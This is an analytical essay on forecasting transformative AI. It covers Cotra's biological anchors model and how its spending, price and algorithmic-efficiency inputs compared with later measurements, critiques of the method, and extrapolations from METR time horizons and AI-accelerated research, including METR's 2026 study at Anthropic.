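H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. It might be a second for a network that predicts the next word, and years for one that runs a company. The formula gives 3 × 10^31 FLOP at 30 seconds, about 3 × 10^34 at nine hours, and about 3 × 10^37 at one year. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty in these three hypotheses.

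The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-like speed but assumes only as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as there are bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. A model with fewer parameters needs less training data, but Cotra combined this with a long horizon.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP required | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
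| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network, horizon of months to years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI. Cotra's draft also gives about 10^31 for the shortest horizon and 10^38 for the longest. The exact figures at the extremes hardly affect the overall median. The hypotheses that require less compute than the middle one have a combined weight of 35%, and those that require more, including "none", also have 35%, so the overall median is close to the middle hypothesis, 3 × 10^34.

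### When someone could afford it

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. For most of the hypotheses, she expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit, which was a 1,000-fold reduction for the middle hypothesis.

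The table works through the middle hypothesis with these assumptions, taking 1% of American output as the spending limit.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

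In this example, a developer could first afford the training in about 2044. The full calculation uses a wide range of values for each hypothesis and assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if none of them is enough. It gives an 8% chance of arrival by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### How the inputs turned out

Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of these assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. The assumptions about spending and price were close. For example, Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run was 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of about $400 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. Costs had risen about 80-fold since 2020, when GPT-3 cost about $5 million.

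| Input | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.32× | 1.49× | 1.8-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3× | 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 230-fold |

Effective compute grew about 140,000-fold in five years at the measured rate, compared with about 600-fold at the assumed rate. Growing by the remaining factor of 230 would take more than four additional years at the assumed rate. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

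The 3.6 figure needs some care, because Alexander uses the same number for the measured growth of computation without algorithmic gains. It also can't be the rate for the whole forecast. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the middle hypothesis required 11 orders of magnitude more. Starting from mid-2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would reach that level by 2040. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5 times a year, which would reach it by 2048 and fits the published median better. If 2.5 is the fairer comparison, the five-year gap is about 1,400-fold.

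Alexander also says that Cotra ignored the growing length of training runs. This is probably unfair, because Cotra forecast the cost of the whole run, which already includes the effect of its length. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much.

### Why the algorithm estimate was so low

Cotra admitted to having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and to spending less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Cotra argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but not on a model that nobody has trained yet, and that such a model might also require separate advances in language, vision and movement.

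This caution explains less than a third of the error. If Cotra had used the 16-month doubling time unchanged, she would have forecast 13-fold growth in efficiency over five years, compared with 243-fold at the measured rate.

Alexander blames the choice of task, arguing that matching AlexNet was easy and that progress on harder tasks is faster, but Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate for a harder image target. Their paper also reported much faster progress in machine translation, which was a warning sign. Cotra relied on the longer record, which is usually sensible, but that record covered image recognition, and the developers who later spent the most were training language models.

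The measured rate of efficiency growth is also uncertain. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI, which later gave a range of 2 to 50 times a year. Combined with the measured growth in computation, that range puts the crossing date for the middle hypothesis between 2025 and 2033. Since 2025 passed without transformative AI, either efficiency grew less than 50-fold a year or the hypothesis underestimates the computation required.

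### Davidson's extension and the 2030 date

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI that helps with AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that Davidson's model splits this research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do all of them. As AI does more of the work, research speeds up, algorithms improve faster, and the next model is more capable. In Davidson's main estimate, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so 16 times the effort makes algorithms 32 times as efficient.

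According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He adds that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox substitutes Epoch AI's growth rates, and that this matches what many people now expect.

That date depends on a lower computation requirement as well as the measured growth rates. Crox started from a version of the model in which the economy was fully automated in about 2040, and the measured rates brought this forward only to late 2034. Crox then cut the computation required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, which brought it forward to late 2028. Crox's scenarios, some of which assume that growth slows, averaged 2030. The lower requirement rests on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which Crox admits is hard to support with data.

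The model with corrected inputs is not a successful forecast, at least not yet. Crox made the corrections in 2025, knowing how the inputs had turned out and that many people in the field expected AI soon. Crox's most aggressive scenario had AI able to do all economic tasks by the end of 2026, which looks wrong as of early December. The central date is still years away.

The compute requirement remains the least tested number in all these models. It can be tested as effective compute passes the figure for each hypothesis in turn. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute passed the lifetime hypothesis's 10^28 FLOP in about late 2024, and no transformative model followed. It should pass 10^32, the figure for the shortest horizon, in late 2028, and 3 × 10^34 in early 2031. Later models have not replaced the method, since Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both took their requirement from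 it.

Alexander thinks AI's progress on long tasks has already ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems can do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the world. But Cotra's horizon measures how much data it takes to judge a change during training, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Cotra explicitly allowed that skills learned over short horizons might transfer to long ones. Success on hours-long tasks is therefore weak evidence about the horizon required.

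### What tournament forecasters expected

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast several of the same inputs. The table compares Cotra's forecasts with those that researchers derived from the tournament.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Tournament, 2022 | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | about $400 million |
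| Halving time of the price of computing | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Halving time of computation required | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

The tournament forecasters did better on algorithms, though the organizers had asked them only about image recognition and they still predicted far slower progress than occurred. They did much worse on spending. GPT-4 probably cost about $50 million in 2022, so developers had exceeded the forecast for 2025 within months. The high end of the tournament's range was only about $70 million, and the forecasters expected the cost to double only every 8.4 years afterward.

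The tournament's forecasts came a few months before ChatGPT, which may excuse some of their errors, but Cotra had made a far better forecast two years earlier. Putting the tournament's inputs into Cotra's model, with the same computation requirement, moves the median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2090. Better information about algorithms would have made the date earlier, but the errors on spending and prices more than offset that.

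### Do the anchors mean anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2021 essay that the amount of computation brains use is no guide to how much engineers will need. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrates the problem with a Victorian scientist who sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as large as the Moon. Yudkowsky also expected transformative AI long before 2050, because if the current method would take that long, researchers would find a new one much sooner.

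Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. Training one enormous model with known methods was only one possible route to AI, and Cotra did not claim that AI would arrive that way. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. This is a reasonable use for a brute-force calculation, but Cotra offered the median as a central estimate, and readers mostly remembered that number. Limits are also less useful than a central estimate to someone deciding how urgently to act.

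Alexander partly sides with Cotra in his 2026 post-mortem. He argues that effective compute has been a good guide to progress since 2020, that no new paradigm has replaced the current one, and that the strange anchors at the extremes cancel out. One critic replied that reasoning models were just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because developers could now improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers as well as when it trains.

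Both sides are partly right about reasoning models. The immediate gain, which Epoch AI estimated at roughly tenfold for o1, equaled only about one year of growth at the measured rate, so Cotra's model could easily accommodate it. But capabilities also began to improve faster afterward, and nothing in Cotra's model would have predicted that.

The critic's argument about method is harder to answer. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a modest factor and the errors partly cancel. If five inputs are each off by about a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But one wildly wrong input ruins the product, however carefully the forecaster estimates the rest. Averaging several anchors reduces random errors, but it does not help if none of them is related to what AI needs. The critic compares the result to an economic forecast that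 balances a small chance of the Second Coming against a small chance of alien technology.

As Alexander notes, dropping the extreme anchors would hardly change the median, so the date depended almost entirely on one hypothesis, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That makes his point a poor defense of using the extreme anchors. The anchors' agreement around 2050 was also weaker evidence than it looked, because they used the same forecasts of prices and spending, and largely the same forecasts of algorithms.

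### A few parameters decided the date

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the long report added little to its assumption that Moore's law would continue, and noted in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress had very little support. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist picked the wrong parameter but was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. In the simple calculation, raising only algorithmic growth from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3 per year moves the crossing date for the middle hypothesis from 2049 to 2035.

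Changing several inputs at once can hide how much each one matters. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander changed the weights, sped up algorithmic progress, slowed the fall in computing prices and lowered both economic growth and the spending limit. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and Alexander concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some of them moved the median earlier and others moved it later, so their effects partly cancelled out.

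Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving times of computing prices and algorithmic requirements, even though it gave the computation requirement a very wide distribution. He also correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

Under the middle hypothesis, if algorithmic efficiency could grow anywhere from 1.1 to 3 times a year and nothing else is uncertain, the crossing date ranges from 2035 to 2055. Cotra's spread of dates came almost entirely from uncertainty about how much computation is required. A wide distribution for algorithmic growth would have raised the 8% chance of arrival by 2030, because fast growth would have made even some of the larger requirements achievable much earlier.

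## How much weight to give predictable and unpredictable inputs

Changing one growth rate in the biological anchors model moved its forecast date by 14 years. A simpler model shows when an input has that much influence. Suppose advanced AI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training runs provide. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, they add 0.56 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, and the gap closes in about 5.8 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

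| Changed assumption | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Computation grows 3× a year | 6.3 |
| Computation grows 5× a year | 5.1 |
| Efficiency grows 2× a year | 7.0 |
| Efficiency grows 50× a year | 2.7 |
| Gap of four orders of magnitude | 3.9 |
| Gap of eight orders of magnitude | 7.7 |

The range for computation roughly covers the published estimates, and the range for efficiency is Epoch AI's. Uncertainty about efficiency moves the date by 4.3 years, compared with 1.2 years for computation. The size of the gap matters almost as much as efficiency, and nobody can measure it in advance.

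In the central forecast the two inputs count almost equally, since computation accounts for 54% of the yearly progress. A forecaster can't rely only on the better-known one, because the calculation multiplies them.

### A range for every input

Forecasters usually give every input a probability distribution and simulate thousands of futures. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. If the 80% range for computation is 3 to 5 times a year, and yearly growth in orders of magnitude follows a bell curve for each input, the median time to close the gap is 3.8 years, with an 80% range from 2.6 to 6.8.

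Learning the exact growth rate of computation would shorten that range from 4.2 years to 4.1, while learning the exact growth rate of efficiency would shorten it to about half a year. Research on efficiency is therefore far more useful to this forecast than better chip data, although Epoch AI expects the uncertainty about software progress to be very hard to reduce.

The range also leans toward later dates, because slow growth delays the date more than equally surprising fast growth brings it forward. The AI Futures Project gave a reader another reason for a long tail of late dates. It projects that computation and human research staff will both grow more slowly over time.

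A simulation that draws a new growth rate for efficiency every year makes the range too narrow, because high and low draws cancel out. The 80% range shrinks to between 3.1 and 4.9 years. But the range from 2 to 50 mostly reflects uncertainty about the long-run average, which doesn't cancel out, so each simulated future should draw one rate and use it for every year.

Distributions also can't account for mistakes in the model itself, and forecasters may misjudge which way those mistakes skew the results. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, got a 70% chance from the group's model that AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive by January 2030. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland also moved dates later to allow for unknown errors. Three months later, the whole group moved its forecasts much earlier in response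 to new evidence.

### When computation and software move together

The simple model treats the two growth rates as independent, but some algorithms help more at larger scale. Using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as budgets grew, doubling about every 7 months. It estimates that if computation had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

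In the model, we can assume that half of efficiency growth depends on growth in computation. If computation stops growing, efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3.

| Growth of computation | Years to close the gap, independent inputs | Years, linked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6× a year | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1.9× a year | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| None | 12.6 | 25 |

Uncertainty about computation therefore matters more than it first seemed. Varying its annual growth factor from 3 to 5 now moves the date by 1.7 years instead of 1.2.

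Forethought applies the same reasoning to a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a developer at the cap would become 1,000 times more efficient in 6.3 years. If efficiency doubles only every 13 months, the same gain takes almost 11 years, and the cap would delay developers for longer than its supporters thought.

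The rate of progress at fixed computation could be even lower, because most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers. But Forethought also sees a case for faster progress: if each scale of computation makes new algorithms useful, the next scale may offer more of them than the last. Past progress could therefore overstate or understate future progress.

### Adding a chance of a breakthrough

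Another approach adds a yearly chance of a breakthrough to the smooth trend. Yudkowsky's criticism of the biological anchors implies that this mostly makes the forecast date earlier, because researchers will switch to a new method only if it is better.

This works if the trend really describes one method. The measured trend in efficiency doesn't, because it already includes the switch to Transformers and other large changes. Suppose small gains raise efficiency twofold a year and the rest comes from tenfold jumps, which arrive at random once every 5.7 years on average. Efficiency still grows threefold a year on average. The possible outcomes are:

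- Two or more jumps arrive in time, and the gap closes in less than 5.8 years (27%).
- One jump arrives in time, and the gap closes in 5.8 years (37%).
- No jump arrives in time, and the gap closes later, after at most 7.0 years (36%).

A forecaster who kept the threefold trend and added the same jumps on top would get a median of 4.8 years and no date later than 5.8 years. That median is a year too early because it counts breakthroughs twice, once in the trend and once as added jumps. Yudkowsky's argument is right about the current method, but a forecast that uses the average trend has to allow for the possibility that a jump doesn't happen.

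Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, because developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. If those arguments had held, AI might have been able to complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark by February 2026, so the arguments were about half a year early rather than wrong.

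The breakthrough rate is hard to estimate. Transformers in 2017, the corrected balance of model size and data in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024 make three large changes in about ten years. If such changes arrive at random, an 80% interval for the underlying rate runs from one every nine years to one every year and a half. Other people would list different changes, which adds to the uncertainty.

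### Combining several models

When no single method is reliable, a forecaster can use several. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) starts by distinguishing an inside view, which predicts something from a detailed picture of how it works, from an outside view, which assumes it will behave like similar things in the past. The outside view works best when many past cases have similar causes, and the inside view when people understand the causes well and there are few similar cases.

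Advanced AI fits neither description. For such cases, Yudkowsky recommends drawing loose qualitative conclusions from the causes, and only when the evidence strongly favors one side. The economist Robin Hanson prefers to rely on categories that have already proved useful elsewhere. Yudkowsky objects that everyone who uses an outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, picks different cases and gets a different answer.

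Muehlhauser recommends using many sets of cases, weighting them by relevance, and adjusting the result for what the forecaster knows about the causes. For algorithmic efficiency, these sets could include hardware costs, which mostly follow trends, and textbook algorithms, which improve in rare large steps. Treating language models as a mixture of the two is more reasonable than choosing one.

If one model gives a date 3 years away and another gives 15, averaging the dates gives 9 years, which neither model supports. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both possibilities. A comment under Muehlhauser's post describes a subtler problem, which Monteith and colleagues studied in 2011. Standard Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is correct, so as data accumulate it puts nearly all the weight on a single model. In their tests, a method that searched for the best mixture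 of models did better.

The adjustment step is harder to do well. Muehlhauser's example is clock speed, which someone who understood the heat problem could have forecast better than by extending the trend. A commenter asked whether anyone had done so, and a researcher who later looked into it found warnings but no one who had predicted that scaling would stall.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project combined models to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. The models used the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programming, and AI companies' revenue. For the speed-up model, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, guessed that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AI could replace programmers at a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,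 and gives a date of about May 2028. A doubling every 3.5 months would give about November 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same person had guessed the settings for all three, and all three used the same model of how effective compute would grow, so they could easily agree and all be wrong, like the biological anchors that agreed on dates around 2050.

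### Extrapolating what AI can do

A forecaster can also extrapolate results instead of inputs. The best-known series comes from METR, which measures how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, reflects computation, algorithms and data together, so the forecaster doesn't have to weight them.

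The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but growth has sped up. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extending the historical rate through 2025 would have underestimated the year-end horizon by a factor of about two, a small error compared with those for algorithmic efficiency. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

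Forecasting a date also requires a threshold, and nobody knows what task length corresponds to advanced AI. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

| Task length required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | May 2030 |

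The choice of threshold moves the date by 14 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one, so this method has an uncertainty similar to the unknown gap in effective compute. The required success rate also matters, since the same model's horizon was only about 70 minutes at 80% reliability.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon reaches a working year in late 2027 and becomes infinite under the formula in 2029. Forecasters disagree about whether to expect such a curve. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, covers the question "When do time horizons go infinite?" An infinite horizon would mean only that AI could do tasks of any length at least as reliably as the people METR compares it with.

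METR is also running out of good tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on METR's latest tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Their update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

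The method is seriously limited because reasoning training works best on tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to put in a test. If automating research depends on choosing good research questions, the time horizon could keep doubling while that ability improves more slowly.

### When AI speeds up its own development

The simple model leaves out the feedback loop in Davidson's extension of the biological anchors, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it.

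The strength of the loop depends on the return to research effort, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when total past effort doubles (1.25 in Davidson's main estimate). Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

1. Efficiency doubles, so the same chips can do twice as much research per month.
2. To double efficiency again, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
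3. If r is 1, the required effort and the speed of research have both doubled, so the next doubling takes as long as the last.
4. If r is above 1, the required effort grows by less than the speed, and each doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each one takes longer.

Each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the time needed for ten doublings, a roughly 1,000-fold gain, if the first takes four months.

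| Return to research effort (r) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98 months |
| 1 | 40 months |
| 1.25 | 23 months |
| 2 | 13 months |

Epoch AI describes the published estimates of r as very uncertain, with some above 1 and some below. It also points out two errors that bias them in opposite directions. Many assume that efficiency grows 3-fold a year. If it really grows 10-fold with the same research effort, r is about twice as high. But the estimates also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. If half the gains came from scale, r is half as high. The first correction would raise an estimate of 1.2 to 2.5, and the second would lower it to about 1.3.

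Anson Ho, who wrote the review, concluded in February that a software explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He put roughly a 15% chance on progress as extreme as five orders of magnitude in a year. Better data could weaken the computing bottleneck, since developers might improve training tasks without larger runs.

Diminishing returns to parallel work also limit the loop. Twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice the progress, because some repeat each other's work and others wait for results. If research speed rises only as the 0.7 power of research labor, progress accelerates only when r × 0.7 is above 1. An r of 1.25 is then no longer enough, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. Estimates of r from growing human teams already include some of this loss, so applying the full 0.7 exponent to them would count part of it twice.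 But companies could multiply AI researchers far faster than they ever hired people, and there are no data on how much progress would be lost at that speed.

Until AI does all the research, the remaining human work can be the bottleneck. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster programming raises research output much less when other work limits it, although some of his colleagues disagree. If programming takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the speed, unless researchers can substitute the faster programming for other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking harder about which to run.

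### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026 there was little direct evidence on how strong this loop is. Then METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

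The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In the simple model, if the whole field kept up the faster pace without accelerating further, the six orders of magnitude would take 5.3 years at an estimate of 1.1, 4.1 years at 1.4, 2.9 years at 2 and 2.0 years at 2.9.

Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

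*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also highlights that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. This is evidence against the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but a bottleneck can go unnoticed until AI has done most of the easier work. The 80% attributed to AI is only METR's guess.

### How the AI Futures Project's forecast changed

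The AI Futures Project's model combines most of these ideas. Effective compute determines how capable AI is, which determines how much programming it can do and how good its research judgment is. AI and human researchers, along with the compute available for experiments, determine the speed of software progress, which raises effective compute. Growth in chips and human staff comes from separate forecasts. In August 2026 the project began to simulate training runs, so that a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new model with it. This change made very fast acceleration less likely in the model.

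In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the final stage of their *AI 2027* scenario, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress stayed at 65% of the predicted pace. But the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's findings is five months ahead of the scenario.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires much more than employees working 1.7 times faster. In the simple model, progress would rise from 1.03 to 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. If computation keeps growing at the same rate, the whole increase has to come from software. Software efficiency would then have to grow 16-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which is about 2.5 times as fast in orders of magnitude.

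Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. They used several simple extrapolations and a version of their model that keeps only simulated futures with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
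| Programming speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

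The methods are less independent than the table suggests, because most use evidence about the same company over roughly the same year. Two also rely at least partly on employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too high. Another problem is that the filter keeps only futures that the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. The group has not yet settled on why the model was wrong, so it is hard to know which settings to change.

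Others read METR's findings in similar ways. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects reactions from many skeptics and from people who have shortened their forecasts, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

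The gap between Patel's date and the filtered model's shows that a single study can leave people far apart when they disagree about how the loop will behave. The evidence supports moving forecasts much earlier, because METR measured the least certain input directly and found it growing faster. But a range from 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to identify a particular year, and the study covers one company for a few months. The filtered model's median is February 2027, less than three months away, so forecasters will soon be able to score it.
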